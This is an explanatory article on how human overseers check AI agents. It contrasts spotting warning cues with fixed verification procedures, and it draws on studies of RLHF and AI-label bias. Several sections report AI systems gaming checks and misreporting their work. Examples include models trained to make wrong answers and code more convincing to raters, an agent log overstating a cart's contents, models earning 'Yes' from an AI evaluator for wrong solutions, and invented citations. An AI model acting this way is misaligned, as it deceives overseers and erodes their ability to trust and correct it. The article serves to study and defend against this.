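# Teaching Human Overseers to Check AI Agents by Procedure Rather Than by Cues of Error

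## What does it mean to check an AI agent by cues or by procedure?

Human oversight of AI agents means watching, approving, correcting and stopping AI systems that carry out tasks for people. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight more generally as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Agents need oversight because they make mistakes that cost money or that nobody can undo. The European Union's AI Act also requires it for high-risk AI, including the ability to notice anomalies, interpret outputs, and disregard, reverse or override them.

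Rules of this kind list what people must be able to do but give little detail on how they learn to do it. Broadly, people can learn what bad output tends to look like, or they can learn a fixed set of steps to carry out however good the output looks.

### Agents and their overseers

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, sending messages or making payments. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent works in a loop, as the AI company Anthropic describes in *Trustworthy agents in practice*. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs help from a person. Given photos of receipts from a business trip, an agent might transcribe them, sort the expenses and submit them through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent might ask permission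 to look up the expense policy before trying again.

An *overseer* is a person who approves, rejects or reviews what an agent does, often the user who gave it the task. The overseer's verdict decides, for example, whether a payment goes out today. A *rater* judges AI outputs in a study or to produce training data, so a rater's verdict can change later models.

An overseer judges an agent's work mostly from text and pictures on a screen. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, use the word *trace* for the information a system gives about its agent's progress: the planned steps, a description of each action and the reason for it, summaries, references and screenshots. The overseer may see only a proposal before an action, and a final answer or a finished file afterwards. Much of this material comes from the agent being checked, and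 it can differ from what happened. In one session that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed, a person ordering food through an agent believed a log that listed three items as added to the cart, when the cart held two.

An overseer can act before the agent starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who use agents and sorted their oversight into four forms. Developers set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent may never delete. They draft a plan with the agent. They can watch it work and interrupt it, and they review the result when it has finished. Anthropic's apps have controls for some of this. A user can let the agent read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation, or can approve a whole plan at once.

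People now approve single actions less often, at least in coding. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that a second AI model would review its coding agent's actions by default, in place of the person. Anthropic warns in the documentation that this mode does not replace review of sensitive operations. Human checking therefore moves towards plans, finished work and the few actions where a mistake would do too much harm.

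A person at one of these points may still be unable to check anything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives four reasons: the person sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check the work, or has no authority to stop it.

### Misses and false alarms

An overseer can make two kinds of mistake. A *miss* is accepting a bad output, and a *false alarm* is rejecting a good one. Each has its own rate:

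- miss rate = bad outputs accepted ÷ all bad outputs
- false alarm rate = good outputs rejected ÷ all good outputs

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 payments and 5 of them are wrong. An overseer who approves everything makes the right decision 995 times but misses all 5 errors, a miss rate of 100 per cent. An overseer who rejects everything misses no errors but also blocks all 995 correct payments, which makes the agent useless. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of an overseer, and so is the miss rate alone.

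According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, the aim is to accept correct output and override incorrect output case by case, rather than trust or distrust the system as a whole. The survey distinguishes between being able to tell good advice from bad and acting on that judgement. People don't always do both. A participant in the sessions run by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that the agent was not using the official website for ticket prices, remarked that this rather defeated the point, and trusted the agent anyway.

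Missed errors are hard to count because they go unrecorded. Researchers therefore plant known errors, called *seeded errors*, and measure whether checkers find them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers can do the same with their own overseers.

### Cues and procedures

A *cue* is a feature of the output, or of the agent's account of its work, that the overseer takes as a sign of quality or error. The developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues use many cues. Some judge the work by whether the plan looks sound. One skims the list of new functions for any that seem out of place, and checks that the agent's work fits the reasons it gave. An unusually long run can count as a bad sign, because agents tend to drift from their task as a session goes on.

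A *procedure* is a fixed set of steps the overseer carries out whether or not anything looks wrong. The most important step in most procedures is *independent verification*, which means testing a claim or an action against evidence that the agent did not supply or select. This should be *revealing evidence*, meaning a test result or source that would come out differently if the output were wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in programming, between generic surface checks and checks that produce diagnostic evidence. Activity alone does not show that an overseer is following a procedure, or even checking, because, as the paper also points out, a person can keep prompting an agent, approving its commands and requesting fixes without ever evaluating the substance of its work.

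The difference matters partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it. A reviewer may also adopt the agent's framing of the problem. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, the check then measures whether the reviewer conforms to the agent rather than whether the agent's claim is valid.

The way developers train AI models may make cues even less reliable. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. If raters reward whatever looks right, the model learns to produce persuasive output, which can then mislead the next set of raters. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could become a loop with agents. A tired overseer approves an action because the explanation reads fluently, the developer counts the approval as a success, and further training produces more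 such explanations.

### One invoice, checked both ways

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle invoices from suppliers. Similar software is already on the market. SAP's *Autonomous Finance* advertises an agent that processes payment requests from documents and emails, then triggers the payments.

The agent asks for approval to pay €18,400 to a packaging supplier. The invoice matches a real order but has a new account number. The agent explains in a note that the supplier has changed banks and announced this by email last week. In fact, a criminal has broken into the supplier's mailbox, copied a genuine invoice and replaced the account number. This common fraud is known as business email compromise, and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts losses from it at $3 billion for 2025.

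An overseer who works by cues opens the invoice and the email. The invoice's logo and layout match last month's. The email comes from the supplier's real address, because the criminal is using the supplier's mailbox. It has no spelling mistakes, though this is no longer very reassuring. Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* contrasts the perfect grammar of AI-written messages with the typo-filled phishing of the past. The agent's reasons are clear and refer to the right email, so the overseer approves the payment. These observations were all accurate, but the overseer would have made the same ones if the supplier really had changed banks. The agent's note was especially weak evidence because the agent took its explanation from the criminal's email.

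An overseer who works by procedure takes the same steps for every change of bank details, however ordinary it seems. The first step is to call the supplier and ask which account it uses. The phone number must come from a record older than the email, such as the original contract, because an agent that believed the email may have updated the supplier's phone number along with its bank account. The supplier gives the old account number, which exposes the fraud. The call is independent verification, and the answer is revealing evidence because a supplier that had changed banks would have given the new number.

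The overseer also asks a second approver, who has not seen the first verdict. An approver who had seen it would be doing a *primed check* and would be more likely to agree. People can also put in less effort when they share a task, which is called *social loafing*, so a second approver may add less than the company expects.

Finally, the overseer holds the payment for a day. This is a *cooling-off period*, a required wait between a proposed action and its approval or execution. It gives the supplier time to return a call and makes a demand for immediate payment less effective, though the wait itself does not test anything.

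This procedure starts only if someone notices that the bank details have changed. If the overseer relies on the agent's summary to learn of the change, and the summary omits it, nobody makes the call. A better first step is to compare the account number on the payment with the number in a supplier file that the agent cannot edit. The overseer can do this without suspecting that anything is wrong.

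### Checklist items that ask for a look and items that ask for an act

Overseers with a checklist may still be checking by cues. If an item reads "Does the log look complete?", an overseer can tick it after a glance. "Open the account and compare the balance with the log" is a procedure because it specifies an action whose result depends on the state of the account.

| Item that asks for a cue | Item that asks for an act |
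|---|---|
| Does the log look complete? | Open the account and compare the balance with the log. |
| Does the email seem to come from the supplier? | Call the supplier on the number in the contract. |
| Is the agent's reason for the payment convincing? | Find the order and the delivery record and compare the amounts. |
| Does the summary of the file changes make sense? | Open the changed files and compare them with the earlier versions. |

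Real advice usually mixes the two. As of 2020, the FBI's guidance on this fraud told readers to examine the email address and spelling carefully, which is a search for cues. The same list told them to look up the company's phone number themselves and call, and to verify any change of account number with the person who requested it. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* lists "red flags", such as urgency or a request for confidentiality, under one heading and the rule about calling a known number under another.

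The wording of an item can also mislead. IC3's *Business Email Compromise (BEC)* tells readers to "verify" a sender's email address by making sure that it appears to match the person it comes from. "Verify" sounds like a test, but the reader only has to look at the address, and the one in the packaging example would have passed. Some actions don't test anything either. An overseer who "opens the account" by clicking on a screenshot in the agent's trace still sees only what the agent supplied. Overseers can sort most items by asking whether the evidence comes from somewhere other than the agent and whether it would look different if the agent were wrong.

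### The case for each

The main argument for procedures is that they do not depend on the error being visible. The phone call works as well against a perfect forgery as against a clumsy one, so neither a criminal nor a model that has learned to look right gains anything by making its work look more convincing. The call also takes little skill, so a new employee can make it as well as a veteran.

But a procedure detects only the errors its steps test for. Suppose the invoice had been genuine and the agent had misread €18,400 as €81,400. The supplier would have confirmed its account number, and the overpayment might well have gone through. Procedures also take time on every good payment. And an overseer who rejects a genuine invoice because the supplier did not pick up the phone has raised a false alarm.

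Checking by cues takes seconds, and agents produce so much work that overseers have to rely on cues to some extent. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers and regard their shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Experts can also notice signs that no checklist contains. A clerk who has dealt with the packaging firm for ten years may see at once that €81,400 is more than the firm normally bills in a year, or that it never sends invoices mid-month.

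Training can cover both cues and procedures. The "critical evaluation training" that Mitchell and colleagues propose would teach overseers to use cues by covering which errors to expect and how to tell fluent output from correct output. It would also teach them to weigh the agent's claims against external evidence, which is the start of a procedure. How much time to give each depends largely on how often a wrong action leaves a sign a trained person could see, and on whether people keep making phone calls to verify the agent's work after the first hundred have found no errors.

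## Why do convincing outputs mislead the people who check them?

A warning sign helps an overseer only as long as wrong outputs still show it. Developers train AI models partly on human approval, which makes the outputs that people reject rarer. This training tends to remove visible errors first, so the remaining errors look more like correct work. In several experiments, people accepted many such errors, and neither explanations nor tidier logs helped them much.

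### How training on approval removes warning signs

In RLHF, raters first judge a sample of a model's outputs, often within a few minutes each. The developer then trains a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict those judgements, because asking people about every output would cost too much. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model.

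In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities that can diverge during RLHF: whether an output is correct, whether a hurried rater approves it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises the score directly. Correctness also rises if the raters could tell right from wrong, but where they couldn't, the score can rise without any gain in correctness.

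Suppose a model sometimes invents quotations to support a wrong answer. Raters mark down the clumsy ones but approve those that read like the real source. The reward model learns this pattern, so training makes clumsy inventions rarer and convincing ones more common. This can happen without the developer asking for deception or the model intending it. An overseer who has learned to spot clumsy quotations then has fewer cues for detecting wrong answers.

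A model can also gain approval by adding signs of quality, which it can produce even when it is wrong. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Mitchell and colleagues review research that found users also mistake a fluent style or the presence of citations for a sign of accuracy.

The problem is worse when raters see only part of what happened, as they usually do with agents. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that if a model maximises how good its work looks to such a rater, and the work falls short of the best possible, the model must show at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, its work looks better than it is, for example because an agent keeps an error message out of its log. In *overjustification*, it gives up real quality to make good work more visible, for example by spending time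 on reassuring progress reports.

Models can exploit AI evaluators as well as human ones. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an AI evaluator answered questions about a model's solutions, and its answers served as the reward. Accuracy improved at first. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to get a "Yes" for wrong solutions. The model's reasoning also became formulaic and drifted away from the task. Using known correct answers for as few as 1 per cent of the training questions prevented the collapse.

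### What a fading cue tells an overseer

An invented example shows how much an overseer can lose. Suppose an agent's outputs are wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a cue, such as a vague phrase in the agent's explanation, appears in 60 per cent of wrong outputs and 10 per cent of right ones. Of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong and 900 are right. The cue appears in 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones, so the chance that an output with the cue is wrong is:

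60 ÷ (60 + 90) = 40 per cent

Without the cue, the chance is 40 ÷ 850, or 4.7 per cent. The overseer can use the cue to decide where to look, though it doesn't prove anything.

Now suppose that training has removed the vague phrase from all but 10 per cent of wrong outputs, while the agent makes as many errors as before.

| Per 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong | Cue in 60% of wrong outputs | Cue in 10% of wrong outputs |
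|---|---|---|
| Outputs with the cue | 150 | 100 |
| Share of these that are wrong | 40% | 10% |
| Outputs without the cue | 850 | 900 |
| Share of these that are wrong | 4.7% | 10% |
| Miss rate if the overseer rejects only outputs with the cue | 40% | 90% |
| False alarm rate under the same rule | 10% | 10% |

The cue no longer helps distinguish right outputs from wrong ones, because it is equally common in both. An overseer who still relies on it rejects as many good outputs as before and misses 90 errors instead of 40. The overseer may think the agent has improved, because a third fewer outputs show the cue.

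If the vague phrase appeared in even fewer wrong outputs, only 5 per cent of them, outputs with the phrase would be wrong 5.3 per cent of the time and outputs without it 10.5 per cent. The overseer would then be giving extra attention to the safer outputs.

Training may also reduce errors. If only 2 per cent of outputs were wrong, the company would be better off even if the cue were useless. But the overseer couldn't learn this from the cue and would need another way to find out which outputs were wrong, such as seeded errors.

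### The 2024 experiment with human raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF would make wrong outputs more convincing to real people. They used Llama 2 for questions about long texts and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. Each model had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. They sampled 250 questions for each task. Raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which version had produced them.

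In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, hired through the freelance platform Upwork, were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The researchers had started with 45 people and dropped those who did very badly in training, particularly those who just agreed with the model.

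They ran this task with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two AI models and pick the better one.

In the programming task, the model wrote a short Python program to solve a problem. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could write and run their own test cases.

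RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it made the raters much more likely to accept wrong ones:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after RLHF | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Rise in approval, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 |
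| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 |

The first column of results shows the miss rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. A change in which questions the model could answer therefore doesn't explain the rise. A few gullible raters don't explain it either, because between 71 and 90 per cent of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors on the outputs produced after RLHF.

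The raters put at least as much effort into checking outputs from after RLHF as those from before. In question answering, they used the full three minutes for both. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the programs from after RLHF, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests with more varied inputs.

The raters' comments suggest that RLHF made the question-answering model's invented evidence more plausible and its arguments more consistent. Before RLHF, some of the invented evidence was nonsense or had nothing to do with the answer; afterwards, some of it included statistics. The earlier arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which revealed the error, whereas the later ones supported the wrong answer throughout. The later model also used real fragments of the passage that seemed to support its answer, so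 a rater who looked them up would find them.

### Wrong programs that passed the raters' own tests

Running a test instead of reading an argument might not have kept the question-answering raters from being misled. The programming raters ran tests, and they too accepted far more wrong programs after RLHF.

The reward explains much of this. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that raters checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers imitated this by rewarding the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The reward's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement, almost as high as the 0.63 between two raters. The correlation between actual correctness and the raters' verdicts was lower, at 0.49.

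During the study, raters typically wrote three to five tests for these programs. The model had never seen those tests, yet its wrong programs could pass all of them. Wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first one. In one case, the program from before RLHF passed 58.1 per cent of the problem's full set of tests, and the one from after RLHF passed only 32.6 per cent. The rater found the mistake in the earlier program by reading it. The later program was harder to follow, so the rater wrote three tests instead. It passed all three, and the rater accepted it.

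RLHF had also removed cues of error from the code. Raters often began by looking for places where a program might crash on an unusual input, and wrong programs contained fewer of these after training. Those programs also had more complicated branching and fewer helper functions, the small named parts that make a program easier to read. Raters who couldn't follow the logic depended even more on tests.

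Writing and running three small tests is a procedure, and even a form of independent verification. But the tests covered too little, and they were so predictable that a reward based on two simple tests could stand in for them. A fixed procedure can therefore become unreliable, just as a cue can, if models benefit from passing it. Reusing the same few easy inputs is not enough to make a test revealing.

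Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. In programming, a model earned a reward only if its program passed every test, and each problem had 34 tests on average. The models became more accurate, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than with the simpler rewards. Raters of the programs also became better at matching their confidence to their accuracy.

### How far to trust these numbers

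The question-answering figures are probably a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), inspected the code and found that the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training saw only the beginning of each passage, which for about 86 to 88 per cent of questions did not contain enough information to find the answer. On those questions, the model had little to gain except by improving its argument. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the resulting models chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

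They then repaired the setup with Chatbot Arena preferences by supplying the full passages, switching to the newer Llama 3.1 and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and they saw no *reward hacking*, which they define as reward rising while correctness falls. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, still without reward hacking. The original effect therefore depended on more than the missing text.

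Wen's team told them that it had limited the information deliberately, because real raters often lack the time to check long documents. That is true of many raters, but the 2024 paper doesn't mention the cuts and presents its setup as standard practice. A developer who noticed that a model was missing most of the text would normally fix it.

In their critique, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters, so nobody knows whether the remaining 28 per cent of wrong answers were more or less convincing than before. Under their definition, a model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed the same would not count as reward hacking. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in commercial systems that learned from users' reactions.

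They also found problems in the programming setup but did not retrain that model. The setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have favoured dense code, which could explain some of the loss of readability. It seems less likely to explain why wrong programs passed the raters' simple tests, since the model was rewarded for passing simple tests.

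Evidence from larger models is mixed. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared openly available models, most with 8 to 72 billion parameters, before and after *post-training*, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. On 900 questions about law, science and medicine, the rate of invented citations rose from 4.8 per cent before post-training to 56.7 per cent after it. A simple scoring model, given only surface features of the citations and not whether the works existed, scored the post-trained output higher 86 per cent of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

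This pattern fits a model that has learned to look well sourced, but Naboulsi concludes only that reward hacking is possible. The rise was no steeper on the questions where he had predicted the greatest incentive to invent a source. A model that follows instructions, and so supplies citations whether or not it knows any, could produce the same results. For an overseer, the cause matters less than his finding that asking for citations sharply increased invention in post-trained models but not, on the whole, in base models. Asking an agent for sources may therefore produce more invented ones, and the sources don't help the overseer until someone opens them.

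### Do explanations help people spot errors?

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI model's justifications help people judge its answers. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a placement test in mathematics and English each judged eight answers to competition-level maths problems without a justification and eight with one. They judged 127 of 152 answers correctly (83.6 per cent) without justifications and 123 of 152 (80.9 per cent) with them. The difference is too small to show that the justifications did harm, but they clearly gave no large benefit.

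To study more models, the researchers used AI raters, whose verdicts agreed moderately well with the students'. They also needed a score that a rater couldn't raise by accepting everything. They sorted answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater had judged it correctly without the justification. They then measured the rater's accuracy with the justification in each group and took the average:

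*v* = ¼ (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄)

Here each *a* is the rater's accuracy in one group. A rater who accepts every answer is always right in the two groups of correct answers and always wrong in the other two, so the score is 0.5 however accurate the model is.

By this measure, models that gave more right answers tended to produce less useful justifications, mainly for their wrong answers. Preference training had a similar effect in one of the model families. When the AI raters had accepted a wrong answer to a school maths problem without a justification, seeing one led them to reject it 71.7 per cent of the time before preference training but only 60.2 per cent after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made all the answers more fluent and so removed signs of error. Unlike the 2024 experiment, this comparison did not depend on a reward model that couldn't see the question's source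 text. Its weakness is that AI models did the judging.

Writing the justification in numbered steps, a more professional style or simpler language did not consistently improve the score. Making the least confident answers sound less certain hardly helped either, because the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

New information did help. For maths, a model compared the answer with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to show where they disagreed, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and flagged the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. These gains are modest, but presenting the original reasoning better did not reliably produce them.

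### Why a clearer log can leave misses unchanged

An agent's log is also a kind of justification. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies on how people use these logs to check an agent that works in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary log, which many found long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent failed to find the price for a young person and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

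The researchers then tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with its claims linked to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants correctly judged 39 per cent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the summary and 65 per cent with the list, though the ranking is tentative because the displays came with different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often gave reasons like "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." They treated a sensible plan as a sign that the answer was right, but agents can carry out a sensible plan badly.

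The last study compared the ordinary log with an improved one, using an agent that ran on GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025. The improved log linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots, and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the improved log, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary one. They gave 37 correct verdicts out of 48 (77.1 per cent) with the improved log and 35 out of 48 (72.9 per cent) with the ordinary one.

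The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain of two correct verdicts came from rejecting fewer right answers. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). With so few participants, the size of this effect is very uncertain.

One reason may be the green check marks beside requirements that the agent had met. The researchers prepared these by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the log wrongly recorded a step as complete, the display also showed it as complete. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

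Many participants verified the output independently by redoing the task in the browser. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have evened out the results for the two displays. Several participants said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life, especially when little was at stake, so real overseers may miss more than the participants did. They may not realise it, either. People whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed about their everyday use of AI could describe having checked less carefully, but did not necessarily notice it at the time. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), four software engineers in another study became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of what their assistant had produced.

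### When the AI label itself is persuasive

An output can also gain credibility from its source. To separate this effect from the quality of the output, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with the same wrong grade, 5 out of 10. Some were told the grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grader. Each teacher then gave the grade they thought the exercise deserved.

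The exercise had five parts, and a list showed which were right. For some teachers, four parts were right, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed grade was too harsh. For others, only one was right, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposed grade was too lenient. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one.

When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. Adjusted for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and regions, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22 per cent of the average distance from the fair grade under the human label. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. The effect seemed strongest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with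 technology, though the comparisons between groups were less certain.

One possible explanation is that the teachers took a harsh grade as a sign of competence. When questioned later, they rated the AI grader's ability lower than the colleague's overall, but the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. Teachers who thought the grader more competent also corrected it less. But the teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own grades, so they may have been justifying those choices.

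The label had a smaller effect than the wrong grade itself. Even when the teachers believed that a colleague had proposed the 5, they were on average well over a point away from a grade they could have calculated by counting the correct parts and doubling the number. They had all the evidence on the page, which overseers of agents usually don't. However, the case was invented, and completing the online survey earned only a €0.50 donation to charity. Teachers might be more careful when grading a real student, or less careful if they had many other papers to mark.

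These results suggest that overseers should pay particular attention when an agent refuses or penalises someone, such as by rejecting an expense claim or blocking an account, because they may mistake severity for rigour. A general warning may not be enough. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou argues that people need to see when their own judgement is likely to fail and build habits of challenging AI, rather than just hear that it can be wrong.

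## Are people better judges when taught warning signs or when taught to check elsewhere?

Some people judge very well by cues. Experienced nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and worked out which cues they were using. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and a training programme for new nurses then spread widely.

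This programme, which Kahneman and Klein (2009) describe in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, is probably the best case for teaching warning signs. They don't report how many more infections the trained nurses caught, but they explain why cues work well in some jobs and badly in others.

### When to trust a feeling that something is wrong

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein studied how fire commanders make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree about experts but mostly agreed. They think skilled intuition is a kind of recognition, in which a cue in the situation reminds the expert of something they have learned.

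This skill develops only in a regular environment, where the same cues keep pointing to the same outcomes, and only after long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building meets the first condition, because there are probably early signs that it will collapse. A share price doesn't, because traders have already acted on any public information that would predict it.

Experts can't tell from their own confidence whether they have this skill. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. An agent's plan, log and summary may fit together well because the same model wrote all three.

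Whether an overseer's environment is regular depends on the cue. A bill far above what a supplier normally charges is suspicious whichever model processed it. A vague phrase in the agent's explanation may stop being a sign of error when the developer retrains or replaces the model. Overseers can therefore rely on cues about the work longer than on cues about the agent's style.

Feedback on mistakes varies just as much. A programmer who accepts faulty code may see it crash within minutes. A clerk who approves a payment to a criminal may not learn of the mistake until the real supplier asks to be paid, and someone who accepts a wrong figure in a research summary may never find out.

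Misleading feedback is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who seemed good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease, so his predictions came true. Kahneman and Klein call environments that give misleading feedback *wicked*, a term from the psychologist Robin Hogarth.

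An overseer can end up in a similar position. Suppose a clerk blocks every payment that comes with a vague explanation. If nobody investigates the blocked payments, the clerk never learns how many were genuine. Well-explained frauds go through, but weeks may pass before anyone complains, so the clerk's rule seems to be working.

Experience in one part of a job may not help with another. Auditors, for example, can be expert at checking hard figures such as unpaid customer bills but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Similarly, a clerk who is excellent at spotting odd amounts may be no better than others at telling when an agent has treated a forged email as real.

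When cues are weak, Kahneman and Klein often prefer a formula to a person because a formula applies cues consistently. One of their examples is predicting which borrowers will default, which is hard partly because defaults are rare, as are errors by a good agent. But Kahneman and Klein consider a formula suitable only if changing conditions are unlikely to make it obsolete, so an automatic screen for bad outputs could stop working when the model changes.

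### Better judgement or more suspicion?

People who have learned about warning signs may catch more errors simply because they reject more of everything. Psychologists separate this from a real improvement by looking at misses and false alarms together. A common measure of how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones is:

*d′* = *z*(share of wrong outputs rejected) − *z*(share of right outputs rejected)

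Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 per cent becomes 0, and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Someone who rejects the same share of right outputs as of wrong ones has a *d′* of 0, however suspicious they are.

Suppose an overseer rejects 40 per cent of wrong outputs and 10 per cent of right ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.03. After a training course, the overseer rejects 60 per cent of wrong outputs. If the overseer still rejects only 10 per cent of right outputs, the course has improved their judgement. If they now reject about 22 per cent of right outputs, *d′* is unchanged and they have only become more suspicious. With 100 wrong outputs and 900 right ones, the more suspicious overseer would catch 20 more errors but also reject more than 100 extra right outputs.

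### What a warning about AI error achieves

The simplest form of cue teaching is to warn people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested such warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants looked at pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells and judged whether each patient was ill by which colour was more common. A simulated AI displayed its recommendation above each picture.

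The AI was right about 50 of the first 60 samples and wrong about the other ten, all of which had a 60–40 colour split in the same direction. The researchers then had participants judge 25 more samples without the AI to see whether they had started making the same mistake.

In the first experiment, with 175 university students, one group read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 per cent were correct, and a third read neither. The second, with 198 people recruited online, used a more general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated this with 243 people and added a group who received no recommendations.

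| Experiment and group | Wrong advice followed | Same kind of sample misjudged after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no AI at any point | (4% misjudged alone) | 6% |

In the first two experiments, the warnings seem to have helped participants tell wrong advice from correct advice, rather than just making them more suspicious. Warned participants followed less of the AI's wrong advice, and both groups rejected only about 1 or 2 per cent of its correct advice. But in the third experiment, warned participants followed almost as much wrong advice as unwarned ones, and people working alone did far better than either group on the samples where the AI's advice was wrong.

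Some of the finer conclusions are also weakly supported. Vicente and Matute recommend telling people about an AI's errors rather than its accuracy, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. They also conclude from the third experiment that the warning kept people from copying the AI's mistake later. Warned participants made fewer such errors once the AI was off (15 per cent against 24), but this difference was not statistically significant either.

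Knowing how often the AI failed was not enough for people to reject its bad recommendations, because they also had to notice which ones were bad. In the first experiment, the group with no information later estimated the AI's error rate at 22 per cent, closer to the true figure of 17 per cent than either of the other groups. Yet this group followed more of the wrong advice than either of the others.

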